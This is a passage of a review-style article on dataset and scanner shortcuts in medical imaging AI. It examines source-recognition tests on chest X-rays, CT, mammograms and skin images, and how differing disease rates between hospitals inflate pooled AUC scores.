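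Skin images have a similar gap. Gröger and colleagues counted how many diagnoses the public datasets covered each year and found that the number kept rising for light skin but stayed close to zero for dark skin (types V and VI). Adding more images of dark skin would not close this gap if they all showed the same few conditions.

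## How well a model can tell where an image came from

The public datasets differ in machines, file formats and patients, but a difference can affect a model only if it leaves a trace in the image. Researchers check for such traces with a *source-recognition test*, in which they train a classifier to predict an image's source instead of its diagnosis.

### The test

To test how well a model can tell where an image came from, researchers replace each diagnosis with the name of the image's dataset, then retrain the same diagnostic network on the same images with the same preprocessing. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues did this with mammograms from NLBSD, CBIS-DDSM and CMMD. Keeping the preprocessing the same matters because the diagnostic model receives cropped and normalised images rather than raw files, and these steps may already have removed some of the differences between sources.

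The result has to be compared with chance. With four equally large datasets, a random guess is right 25% of the time. If the sizes differ, always naming the largest dataset does better. Rafferty and Rajan use 25% as the chance level for their four-dataset classifier, but MIMIC-CXR supplied 35% of their images, so always answering "MIMIC-CXR" would have been right about 35% of the time. Their classifier did so well that the difference hardly matters, but it would matter for a score of 45%.

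The idea comes from research on ordinary photographs. Biondetti, Gauriau and colleagues (2020), in *Name that manufacturer*, describe how Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which of 12 photograph collections an image belonged to. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Medical images have been much easier to tell apart in tests so far, even though they show the same few organs in shades of grey.

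### Three hospital systems

In an early test on chest X-rays, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues at Mount Sinai (2018) trained a network to identify the hospital system that a frontal X-ray came from. They reported the results in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, an earlier version of their pneumonia paper. The network correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 test images from the NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. The lower rate for Indiana may only mean that the network had few examples to learn from, since Indiana supplied 3,807 images in total and the NIH 112,120. The network didn't need fine detail, since all the images had been shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels.

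To see which parts of the image revealed the hospital, the researchers took 100 NIH X-rays and examined the network's last layer of image features, a 7 × 7 grid of cells. On average, 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough on their own to predict "NIH" with at least 95% certainty, and the lowest count for any image was 21. The corners contributed most. In some images the network had detected the small metal token that radiographers place beside the patient to mark left or right, which differs between hospitals.

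Zech and colleagues conclude that the network didn't need the token because most sub-regions contained signs of the source. That is probably true, but the grid is weak evidence for it. Each cell in the network's last layer draws on a much larger part of the X-ray than the area it covers, so a cell over the lung may still be responding to a token in the corner. A better test is to remove the corners and retrain the network.

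### Four public datasets

Two studies from 2025 repeated the test on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. Rafferty and Rajan kept only the standard frontal view, so the share of bedside X-rays in each dataset could not give the answer away. They trained a DenseNet-161, a large image classifier, on the pixels alone. It recognised at least 99.9% of the images from MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, and 89.7% of those from CheXpert. Most of the CheXpert images it missed must have gone to ChestX-ray14, because the other two datasets had practically no false positives. (The paper also reports that the network wrongly assigned 2.7% of the other images to CheXpert. That can't be right if it recognised nearly all of them.)

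Rafferty and Rajan did not mask any part of the images, and their example images from all four datasets contain text. Their network may have used little more than this text to distinguish the datasets.

Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, went much further in removing the easy clues. They sampled 100,000 frontal images from each dataset, saved them as JPEG files with the same compression setting, and resized them to 512 × 512 pixels, then to 224 × 224 for training. They also normalised the brightness of each image and kept each patient's images on one side of the split. They then trained three networks, AlexNet (2012), ResNet50 (2015) and a vision transformer (ViT, 2021), on four versions of the images. The table gives the F1 score as a percentage, averaged over the four datasets, where guessing would score about 25.

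| What the network sees | AlexNet | ResNet50 | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The X-ray cropped to the lungs, with black squares over the top corners | 97.8 | 99.3 | 95.4 |
| Only heart and lung tissue, everything else black | 95.5 | 99.0 | 91.6 |
| A map of the organs, each a flat region without texture | 85.5 | 86.6 | 68.4 |
| Only the outlines of the organs | 86.3 | 88.6 | 61.3 |

The first two rows show that ResNet50 can tell where a chest X-ray came from almost as well without most of the text and markers. These lie mostly outside the lungs, and removing everything outside the heart and lungs lowered the model's score by 0.3 points.

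Dack and Dai then altered the cropped images in other ways. ResNet50 still scored 97.4 when they shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels and 93.7 at 32 × 32, a size at which a radiologist could diagnose almost nothing. Randomly changing brightness and texture during training, to make the network ignore such features, left the score at 98.3. Cutting the image into patches and shuffling them, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the texture within each patch, left it at 97.8. Only shuffling the individual pixels lowered the score substantially, and it was still 62.5. Shuffling pixels preserves little more than how many are dark, medium or bright, so the distribution of brightness alone must differ between the datasets, even after normalisation. The 35-point difference between the two kinds of shuffling comes from texture and other local structure.

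From this, Dack and Dai conclude that pixel intensity and texture are the main cause and that anatomical structure is "largely irrelevant". The claim about anatomy is hard to reconcile with their own table, where a network that saw only organ outlines scored 88.6. One reason for that score may be that the lungs fill about 26% of the average CheXpert image and 33% of the average PadChest image. The radiographers in Alicante who took the PadChest images may frame the chest more tightly, or more of their patients may be able to stand and take a deep breath, since this study did not exclude bedside X-rays. The outlines also came from a segmentation network, which may make different mistakes on different datasets, and those mistakes would help identify the source.

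### How a machine leaves its mark

Texture differs between sources partly because detectors differ. In every detector, some of the signal from one point spreads into neighbouring pixels, and how far it spreads determines whether the noise looks fine or blotchy. The manufacturer's software then applies its own contrast curve and edge sharpening. In CT, the reconstruction kernel has a similar effect.

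Exporting an image can leave further traces. When someone saves a CT slice with a narrow window, all tissue outside that range turns pure black or pure white, so the share of such pixels reveals the window. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and discards fine detail in each, which can leave a faint grid. Resizing the image later rescales the grid but doesn't necessarily erase it. A limitation of Dack and Dai's preparation is that giving all four datasets the same compression at the end did not give them the same history, because two were already JPEG files and two were in the lossless PNG format. Black borders, burned-in text and the dark ring around a dermatoscope's view are easier to see and crop.

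*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reviews research on a similar division between localised shortcuts, such as a red square added to the image, and diffuse ones, such as noise spread evenly across it. Networks pick up diffuse shortcuts in earlier layers and localised ones in later layers. Masking works on localised shortcuts but not on evenly spread noise, which is as present in the middle of the lung as anywhere else.

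### Machines or patients?

Rafferty and Rajan's test can't show that the signals their network found are unrelated to disease, as they claim, because the datasets differed in their patients as well as their machines. In their selection, 75% of the PadChest images had no finding, compared with 23% of the CheXpert images. Patients over 65 made up 63% of the PadChest cases and 12% of the ChestX-ray14 cases, and age shows on a chest X-ray.

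Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much age alone could contribute. Suppose the three datasets in their study that record age were equally large, and a classifier received only each patient's age group (under 40, 40 to 65, or older). It would do best by choosing PadChest for the oldest group and ChestX-ray14 for everyone else, which would be right about 50% of the time, against 33% by chance. So differences between patients could supply a real part of the signal, but probably not enough to explain scores close to 100%.

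To isolate the scanner's effect, researchers need images of the same patients, or at least similar ones, from different scanners. Biondetti and colleagues came fairly close with 782 head CT scans from two Boston hospitals, half from GE scanners and half from Siemens scanners. They chose scans so that the two groups had similar distributions of age and sex, then converted them all to the same slice thickness and resolution and used a wide window. Their network was tiny by current standards, with three convolutional layers, and received three random slices per patient in random order. Its accuracy was between 98% and 99%, and it never misclassified a Siemens scan as a GE scan.

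This is good evidence that a network can identify the make of scanner from a scan, with two reservations. The paper does not report how each make was divided between the two hospitals, or whether the patients had similar diagnoses. Also, where a scan had no series with 5 mm slices, the researchers interpolated one from thinner slices. Interpolation smooths noise, so if one make needed it more often, the network could have learned to detect the smoothing.

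### One body, thirteen scanners

*A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (Amirian, Bach and colleagues, 2025) used a phantom, an artificial object that stands in for a body, instead of patients. The phantom was a stack of paper printed with iodine ink, which absorbs X-rays, so it looks like a person's torso on a CT scan. Its liver contained six marked regions: two cysts, a metastasis, a haemangioma (a benign tangle of blood vessels) and two areas of normal tissue. The team scanned it on 13 machines from four manufacturers at eight Swiss centres, matching the radiation dose across machines and keeping other settings as similar as the machines allowed. They usually made ten scans per machine at each of five doses.

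Since the anatomy never changed, any difference between the images had to come from the scanning and processing. Amirian and colleagues aligned the scans and measured the typical difference between two of them in Hounsfield units, the standard CT scale, on which air is −1000 and water is 0. At the main dose, repeat scans on one machine differed by 7 to 11 units, compared with 24 to 85 for scans from two machines.

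The make and model do not account for all of this. The 13 scanners included two pairs of the same Siemens model at different hospitals, and the scans within those pairs still differed by 39 and 31 units. Imperfect alignment, which the researchers acknowledge affects the images, may explain some of that difference. The rest would have to come from the individual machine or how its hospital configured it. A dataset description that gives only the scanner model may therefore leave out some differences between sources.

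The team also computed features from one of the cysts, using hand-designed measurements of shape and texture and two neural networks, and plotted each of the three sets so that similar scans lay close together. All three plots showed clusters for each manufacturer and, within these, for particular scanners. Different reconstruction methods on one scanner also formed separate clusters. The researchers did not train a classifier to name the scanner, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with the 99% for chest X-rays. Still, of these studies, this one provides the cleanest evidence that a device leaves a signature independent of the patient, at least for the liver. Paper can't imitate the very low density of lung tissue, so the result may not apply exactly to chest CT.

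### Ultrasound and dermatoscopy

Tests of this kind are scarce in ultrasound. The closest is by Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data). They trained networks to tell which of three GE machines had taken an image of a fetus. They don't report the networks' accuracy, because they were studying whether a network's uncertainty could be used to detect images from an unfamiliar setting.

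The networks trained to tell scanners apart were better at this than networks trained to name the body part in view, both on images from another site and on images from African clinics with simpler scanners. Wong and colleagues think that learning to tell scanners apart makes a network sensitive to texture and noise. That would fit the findings in CT and X-ray, but the evidence is indirect, and all three scanners came from one manufacturer.

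A classifier would very likely separate the three public breast ultrasound datasets that Ellis and colleagues used, but it would be hard to tell why, since scanner, country and patients all change together. A better test would use images from one hospital with several scanners and a shared pool of patients.

There seems to be no published test of this for dermatoscopy, although the ISIC 2019 training set would suit one. A model that always answered "Barcelona" would be right for 49% of its images, so that is the baseline. The images would need careful resizing. The collections differ in image size, as Steppan notes in *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (2021), and HAM10000's images are oblong while Barcelona's are square. Squeezing every image into a square would make round moles from HAM10000 look tall and narrow but leave Barcelona's round, so the network could recognise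 the source from the distortion.

A model might even be able to tell which source an image within HAM10000 came from. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, explain that they had to use different acquisition and cleaning methods because the images were diverse. A classifier that could tell the Vienna images from the Queensland ones might be responding to differences in cleaning, camera or skin.

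### An available cue is not always a used one

A network trained to identify the hospital will use any trace of the hospital in the image, because nothing else lowers its error. A network trained to detect pneumonia benefits from the same trace only if pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another, and even then the benefit can be tiny, as with the two departments at Mount Sinai. Source recognition therefore shows that a cue is available, but not that a diagnostic model uses it. Finding hospital information in the diagnostic model's own features wouldn't show this either, because a network can encode information that doesn't affect its predictions.

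In the phantom study, image features clustered by scanner manufacturer, but this did little harm to tissue classification. Amirian and colleagues trained classifiers on scans from 12 machines to distinguish the four types of liver tissue, then tested them on scans from the thirteenth. Accuracy was between 98.5% and 99.8%, depending on the features used. Every scanner had imaged all six regions, so knowing the scanner did not help identify the tissue. The task was also very easy, as the researchers admit. The training and test scans showed the same six regions of the same phantom, so a model that had merely memorised them would have done well.

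A drop in accuracy on a new scanner does not prove that a model had been using the old scanner as a shortcut, because scanner differences can also hurt a model that has no such shortcut. Biondetti and colleagues inserted artificial spheres, imitating tumours, into half of the head scans from each manufacturer, so the manufacturer did not predict whether a scan contained a sphere. On the medium-difficulty task, models trained only on GE scans classified 92.5% of GE scans and 70.0% of Siemens scans correctly. They found 91.5% of the spheres in the Siemens scans, but also reported a sphere in about half of the Siemens scans that had none. Models trained on Siemens scans, however, were more accurate on GE scans (84.0%) than on Siemens scans (78.0%).

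A failed recognition test is weak evidence that no cue exists. If Dack and Dai had tested only the vision transformer on the organ outlines, they would have reported a score of 61 and missed the information that let ResNet50 score 89.

To show that a diagnostic model uses a cue, researchers must test its diagnoses with and without that cue. For a collapsed lung, the cue is often the chest drain used to treat it. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* cites an experiment by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who found that a network trained on ChestX-ray14 had an AUC of 0.940 for images with drains and 0.770 for images without. The network probably relied on the drain, although some of the difference could arise because collapsed lungs that need a drain tend to be larger and easier to see. A hospital's signature is harder to test this way because every X-ray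 comes from some hospital, and noise texture can't be cropped out. Researchers can instead leave the images unchanged and vary how strongly the hospital predicts the disease.

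## How differences in disease rate turn source into a shortcut

When a disease is more common at one hospital than at another, Bayes' theorem shows how much a model gains by recognising the hospital. Researchers have tested this effect by changing the disease rates in data from two hospitals and by adding a second hospital's data to the training set.

### What a model gains by recognising the source

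Odds express a probability as a ratio, so a 20% chance of disease means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For an image from a known source, Bayes' theorem gives:

odds of disease = likelihood ratio of the image × odds of disease at that source

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such an image occurs among the source's patients with the disease than among its patients without it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

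log-odds of disease = image evidence + log-odds of the source's prevalence

If the disease looks the same at two hospitals and both label it the same way, only the second term differs between them.

Neural networks usually train on a loss that is lowest when the predicted probability of disease for a kind of image equals the disease rate among those images. If a network can tell the sources apart, it lowers its loss by using each source's disease rate. Discussing shortcuts in general, Kina and Petersen (2026) say in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that ordinary training calibrates predictions for each group of images to that group's disease rate in the training data.

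A pooled dataset might contain 1,000 frontal X-rays from CheXpert, where 40.28% show an effusion, and 1,000 from PadChest, where 5.99% do. The natural log-odds are −0.39 and −2.75, so the prior term is 2.36 higher for CheXpert. If an X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 5 for effusion, a model that can't distinguish the datasets has to use the pooled rate of 23%, which gives a 60% chance of effusion. A model that can distinguish them gives 77% if the image came from CheXpert and 24% if it came from PadChest. With a cut-off of 50%, the second model would classify the same lungs as diseased or healthy depending on which dataset the image came from.

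A classifier that uses only the source can do quite well on the pooled images. About 403 CheXpert images show an effusion and 597 do not, compared with 60 and 940 for PadChest. There are therefore 463 × 1,537 = 711,631 pairs of one positive and one negative image. Ranking every CheXpert image above every PadChest image gets 403 × 940 = 378,820 pairs right and 60 × 597 = 35,820 wrong, and the other 296,991 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 0.74. Within either dataset, every image gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.5.

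Adding the prior to real image evidence has the same lopsided effect. The table below assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for patients with and without the disease, and that these curves are the same at both hospitals. The last column is for a hypothetical new hospital where a random half of the images resembles CheXpert and the rest resemble PadChest.

| What the model uses | AUC within each dataset | AUC on pooled images | AUC at the new hospital |
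| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source only | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Lungs, finding hard to see | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lungs and source, finding hard to see | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Lungs, finding easy to see | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lungs and source, finding easy to see | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Within one dataset, the prior adds the same amount to every score, so the ranking doesn't change. At the new hospital, the model adds 2.36 to some patients' scores and not to others', for reasons unrelated to their lungs, so the ranking gets worse. If all of the new hospital's images resembled the same dataset, the ranking would stay the same, but the probabilities could be far too high or too low.

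Kina and Petersen measured this effect using chest drains, rather than hospitals, as the shortcut. They selected CheXpert images so that 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of those without one had no drain. This made the odds of a collapsed lung nine times as high with a drain, a difference of 2.2 in log-odds. Their ordinary network had an AUC of 0.995 on test images in which drain and disease agreed, and 0.23, far worse than guessing, on those in which they disagreed. The simple formula comes fairly close, since adding 2.2 to the evidence for the hard finding in the table gives about 0.98 and 0.32. But the test set had only 100 images, and a drain is much more conspicuous than a hospital's noise texture.

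### Pneumonia at Mount Sinai and the NIH

Zech and colleagues trained one pneumonia model on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both, then tested each on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai and Indiana. They also scored a rule that ranks patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. The table gives the AUCs.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
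| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Hospital's rate only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | |

The model trained on both hospitals was hardly better than the Mount Sinai model at Mount Sinai and slightly worse than the NIH model at the NIH, yet its score of 0.931 on the pooled test set looks like a big improvement. Roughly three quarters of the pairs in that set match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it, and a model can rank those correctly just by recognising the hospital.

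A high pooled score doesn't prove that a model has learned the hospitals' disease rates. The model trained only on Mount Sinai images reached 0.862 on the pooled test, well above its score at either hospital, even though it had no NIH images to learn from. It must have generally given Mount Sinai images higher pneumonia scores than NIH images, perhaps because even the patients there without pneumonia were sicker. Nearly half of Mount Sinai's X-rays show an effusion, compared with 12% of the NIH's.

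To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues then assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with equal rates in men and women. Only the division of cases between the hospitals changed. The third column of the table shows the AUC for predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone, calculated from the two hospitals' pneumonia rates.

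| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Model's AUC, both hospitals pooled | Model's AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose with the imbalance in both directions, as the formula predicts. It rose more when the cases came from Mount Sinai, probably in part because pneumonia was easier to detect there, judging by the single-hospital AUCs.

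The experiment shows clearly that unequal disease rates inflate the internal score, but it only suggests that they make the model worse elsewhere. All four unbalanced models scored lower in Indiana than the balanced one, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays labelled as pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for the balanced model (0.645 to 0.819) and the lowest-scoring model (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. The significance tests compared each model's internal score with its own Indiana score, and did not compare Indiana scores between models.

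### What happens when researchers add a hospital

Compton and colleagues ran a much larger test on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. They used nine labels: seven diseases, "any of these diseases" and "no finding". For each label, they trained one network on images from a single hospital and another on images from that hospital plus a second, then tested both on held-out images from both hospitals. Four starting hospitals, three possible additions and nine labels gave 108 comparisons, each repeated with three random seeds.

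They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups (images with and without the label at each hospital). Adding the second hospital's images to the training set lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test set also included that hospital. When the researchers cut the combined training set to the size of the original one, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons, so some of the benefit of adding a hospital had come from having more images.

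To test whether the networks were using the hospital to predict disease, Compton and colleagues split the test images by whether a rule based only on the hospital would classify them correctly. Suppose effusion is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, so the rule predicts effusion for every image from A and no effusion for every image from B. The rule is right about A's patients with effusion and B's patients without it, who make up the *shortcut group*. It is wrong about A's patients without effusion and B's patients with it, who make up the *leftover group*. If a network has started to use the hospital, its performance should improve on the shortcut group and get worse on the leftover group. There is no reason to expect worse performance on either group if the network has only learned more about effusions.

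Of the 47 comparisons in which worst-group accuracy fell, 37 showed that pattern. This is good evidence of shortcut use, and equalising the disease rates improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47, which supports it further. The researchers also point out that the worst group belonged to the leftover group in 44 of the 47. This is less telling, because the same was true in 48 of the 61 comparisons in which accuracy did not fall.

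Adding ChestX-ray14 worsened results most often, in 59% of cases, compared with 44% for PadChest, 37% for CheXpert and 33% for MIMIC-CXR. For most diseases, the rarer the disease was in the added dataset compared with the original one, the worse the result. Predictions based on the disease and the ratio of its rates in the two datasets correlated at 0.57 with the actual changes, leaving about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

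Worst-group accuracy also has a weakness here, because it depends on the cut-off. The networks chose the likelier of two answers, which amounts to a cut-off of 50%. At that cut-off, a model with accurate probabilities calls an X-ray positive for pneumonia only if the likelihood ratio is above about 14 at MIMIC-CXR's rate of 6.82%, or about 75 at ChestX-ray14's rate of 1.31%. A network that learns the NIH's low rate will therefore miss more of the NIH's pneumonia cases, even if it ranks the NIH's patients as well as before. This may explain some of the harm that Compton and colleagues found, and a separate cut-off for each hospital could remove that part.

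For each trained disease network, they also trained a simple linear classifier to predict the hospital from the activations in the layer before the output. They used only images with the same label, so that the classifier could not infer the hospital from the disease. It distinguished the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals whose images the network had never seen in training. Predicting the disease from the same activations worked only 70% to 80% of the time. The network's output layer therefore has direct access to the hospital signal.

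A very small part of the image can also be enough to identify its dataset. A network trained on the central 8 × 8 pixels picked the right dataset out of four 73% of the time. It distinguished MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from ChestX-ray14 and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy, probably because the first two datasets were JPEG files and the other two come as PNGs. The crop is the size of one JPEG block, so the network may have detected compression and nothing about the hospitals' machines.

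### Why pneumonia suffered and cardiomegaly mostly did not

Adding a hospital improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly almost every time, but rarely improved it for pneumonia and often seriously reduced it. Differences in prevalence between datasets can't explain this. Cardiomegaly ranges from 2.51% in ChestX-ray14 to 17.05% in MIMIC-CXR, a difference of 2.1 in log-odds, while pneumonia ranges from 1.31% to 6.82%, a difference of 1.7. If anything, the hospital is more predictive of cardiomegaly than of pneumonia.

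Compton and colleagues suggest that cardiomegaly is easier to see than pneumonia, so the network can rely less on which hospital an image came from. Cardiomegaly is recognized by the heart's size and shape. Pneumonia can look like fluid or collapsed lung tissue, and doctors diagnose it partly from fever, cough and blood tests, none of which appear on an X-ray. The median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia.

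The formula supports a slightly different version of this explanation. A network with accurate probabilities adds the full prior no matter how clear the image is, but a shift of about 2 seldom reverses the ranking of two patients when the image evidence is strong. In the invented example, adding the source lowered the AUC at the new hospital from 0.80 to 0.72 for the hard finding, but only from 0.95 to 0.93 for the easy one.

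There are other possible reasons. Pneumonia labels depend heavily on how the software handles uncertain wording in radiologists' reports, so they may be less consistent across the four datasets than labels for a large heart. The low accuracies also suggest that the networks missed most of the cases in the worst group. Because pneumonia is so rare, a network with a 50% cut-off makes few positive predictions, and a small downward shift in its predicted probabilities can eliminate many of them.

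Training on several datasets together doesn't always worsen pneumonia detection or improve cardiomegaly detection when performance is measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained at one hospital with networks trained on the same four datasets plus VinDr-CXR. With the joint training, pneumonia AUC fell from 0.764 to 0.738 on CheXpert images but rose from 0.688 to 0.733 on ChestX-ray14 images. Cardiomegaly AUC fell from 0.809 to 0.788 on MIMIC-CXR images.

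### Adding outside cancers to a screening programme

Screening programmes find few cancers, so researchers may want to add cancers from other collections to the training data. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues tried this with mammograms from the Newfoundland and Labrador programme (NLBSD). They used an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features, already trained on mammograms and their reports. They froze its weights and trained only a linear classifier on its features. The test images always came from NLBSD.

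| Training data | AUC on NLBSD | 95% confidence interval | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLBSD | 0.737 | 0.686–0.785 | 66% |
| NLBSD and CMMD positives | 0.644 | 0.582–0.703 | 55% |
| NLBSD and CBIS-DDSM positives | 0.640 | 0.576–0.695 | 55% |
| NLBSD and positives from both | 0.620 | 0.550–0.684 | 53% |

Every addition lowered the AUC. The researchers emphasise that it fell further with two outside collections than with one, but the intervals for the three mixed models overlap almost entirely, so this trend could easily be due to chance. The drop from the first row is more convincing, although the test set can have contained only about 30 examinations with cancer.

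In a source-recognition test by Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues, the same kind of classifier identified the collection almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.9998. They conclude that the added positives pushed the model toward recognising the source instead of the cancer.

All the negatives came from NLBSD, so every image from another collection was positive, which appears to be the extreme case of the formula. If the mixed models had used source as a shortcut, they should have ranked practically every outside positive above every NLBSD negative in a test set with the same composition. But when the researchers added outside positives to the NLBSD test images, the AUCs were only 0.648 to 0.653. Unless those test sets contained very few outside positives, the result counts against the explanation the researchers prefer.

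A source shortcut also can't directly hurt the ranking on the original test set, because every image there comes from NLBSD. The damage has to be indirect, and the study's design allows it to happen in several ways. Each training batch contained 20 positive images. NLBSD has 652 images from examinations with cancer, of which about 450 would be in the training set, whereas CMMD has 3,712 images in total. If the positives in a batch were drawn at random and most of CMMD went into training, only two or three of the 20 would have come from NLBSD, and the classifier would have trained mostly on cancers unlike those in the test set.

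The positive cases also differ in what they show. Kendall, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues (2024) explain in *Full Field Digital Mammography Dataset from a Population Screening Program* that the 149 positive examinations in NLBSD include only confirmed cancers, not every recall. Another 1,516 examinations looked suspicious at first, but further tests found no cancer. CMMD and CBIS-DDSM include biopsied lumps that proved benign. If the researchers added these as "abnormal" cases, the model learned to call a benign lump positive when it came from China and negative when it came from Newfoundland.

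The collections also differ in how cancer cases were imaged. The NLBSD positives are split evenly between left and right breasts, with about four images per examination. Since cancer seldom affects both breasts, roughly half of these images must show the healthy side. CMMD has about two images per patient, so more of its positive images probably show the diseased breast. A classifier trained mainly on CMMD's positives would then rely on obvious lesions and could miss any fainter signs that had helped it classify NLBSD images.

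The frozen encoder limits how far the result applies to other models. A linear classifier can only reweight existing features, whereas retraining the whole network might have produced features that worked for all three collections. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 frozen encoders on 12 outside datasets and found that performance varied with both the encoder and the dataset. One of the two best on average was Mammo-FM, pretrained on 821,326 mammograms from four American institutions (Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues, *Mammo-FM*, 2025). Results from one encoder and one screening programme can't show that outside cancers are harmful in general.

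Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues could separate these explanations with two further experiments. One would add normal mammograms from the same outside hospitals, so that source would no longer predict whether a mammogram is positive. The other would add outside positives while keeping the number of NLBSD positives in each batch fixed.

### When more sources help

In many experiments, adding sources makes a model better. Compton and colleagues found no drop in 61 of their 108 comparisons. Zech and colleagues' joint model scored higher in Indiana than either single-hospital model, even though pneumonia rates differed greatly between its two training hospitals. That result is also uncertain because it rests on 39 cases.

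Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence. They used federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model by exchanging weight updates instead of images. In one experiment, they trained a model on 15,000 X-rays from each of four datasets and tested it on a fifth. They compared it with a model trained on 60,000 X-rays from a single dataset, or on all 15,000 when that dataset was VinDr-CXR. With a standard convolutional network, the four-source model had a higher average AUC in 17 of 20 comparisons. Each test used images from one outside dataset, so differences in disease rates between the training hospitals could not inflate the score.

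The advantage mostly disappears when the four-source model is compared with the best single-source model. On PadChest, the four-source model had an average AUC of 0.828 and the model trained only on MIMIC-CXR had 0.824. On CheXpert, the MIMIC-CXR model was better, at 0.765 compared with 0.745. Training on several sources therefore protects against choosing a bad one, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which hospital's data will suit a new setting. When trained on all the available images, the four-source models beat the single-source models on every dataset, but they also had far more data.

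Pretraining without labels is another way to use data from several hospitals, and it avoids the problem of prevalence because the network can't learn how common a diagnosis is from images alone. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that pretraining on two sites raised the AUC for pneumonia at a third by about 0.095. However, the three sites were the NIH, CheXpert and RSNA, and the RSNA images are a relabelled part of the NIH collection. When either the NIH or RSNA was the new site, pretraining had already included images from the same hospital, and perhaps the same images.

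Outside chest X-rays, the results are mixed. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed, 2026) found that pooling two collections of eye photographs made practically no difference to the AUC on a third. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) predicted deaths from intensive care records, without images. Adding one hospital's records raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. A hospital's data generally helped more if a model trained on that hospital alone already worked well at the target hospital, which researchers can check before pooling the data.

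### When the disease rate is legitimate information

Doctors often use prevalence when making a diagnosis. A shadow on the lung is more likely to be pneumonia in an intensive care patient than in someone having a routine check-up, and a radiologist who ignored that would make worse decisions. Similarly, if a model will only be used at Stanford and Alicante, and 40% and 6% are the true effusion rates among the patients it will see there, then 77% and 24% are the right probabilities for the example X-ray. A model that gave 60% at both sites would be too low for Stanford and too high for Alicante.

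The higher pooled AUC can still represent a real benefit. Suppose two hospitals send their X-rays to one team of radiologists, who read the most suspicious images first. Patients from the hospital with more disease should on average come earlier in the queue, and the pooled AUC measures how good that order is. If each hospital has its own queue, its disease rate does not change the order, and only the AUC within each hospital matters.

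The disease rate in a dataset often differs from the rate in the clinic. Mount Sinai's 34.2% partly reflects a generous labelling rule, and a collection of biopsied lumps contains whatever share of cancers its curators chose. A true rate can also change with the season or when the hospital opens a new ward. A model that has learned to associate the old rate with the look of the images will keep applying it, including to patients elsewhere whose X-rays look similar.

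It is safer to leave the prior out of the image model and add it explicitly. Kina and Petersen give a standard formula for this, which subtracts the log-odds of the old rate and adds the log-odds of the new one. For the example X-ray, switching from CheXpert's rate to PadChest's subtracts 2.36 and lowers the estimated probability from 77% to 24%. The hospital can then see the assumed rate and correct it. But the formula works only if the two datasets differ in prevalence alone. If Stanford's effusions are larger than Alicante's, or its radiologists apply a different standard, the image evidence also changes, and adjusting the prior will not correct for that.

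## Benchmarks whose classes come from different sources

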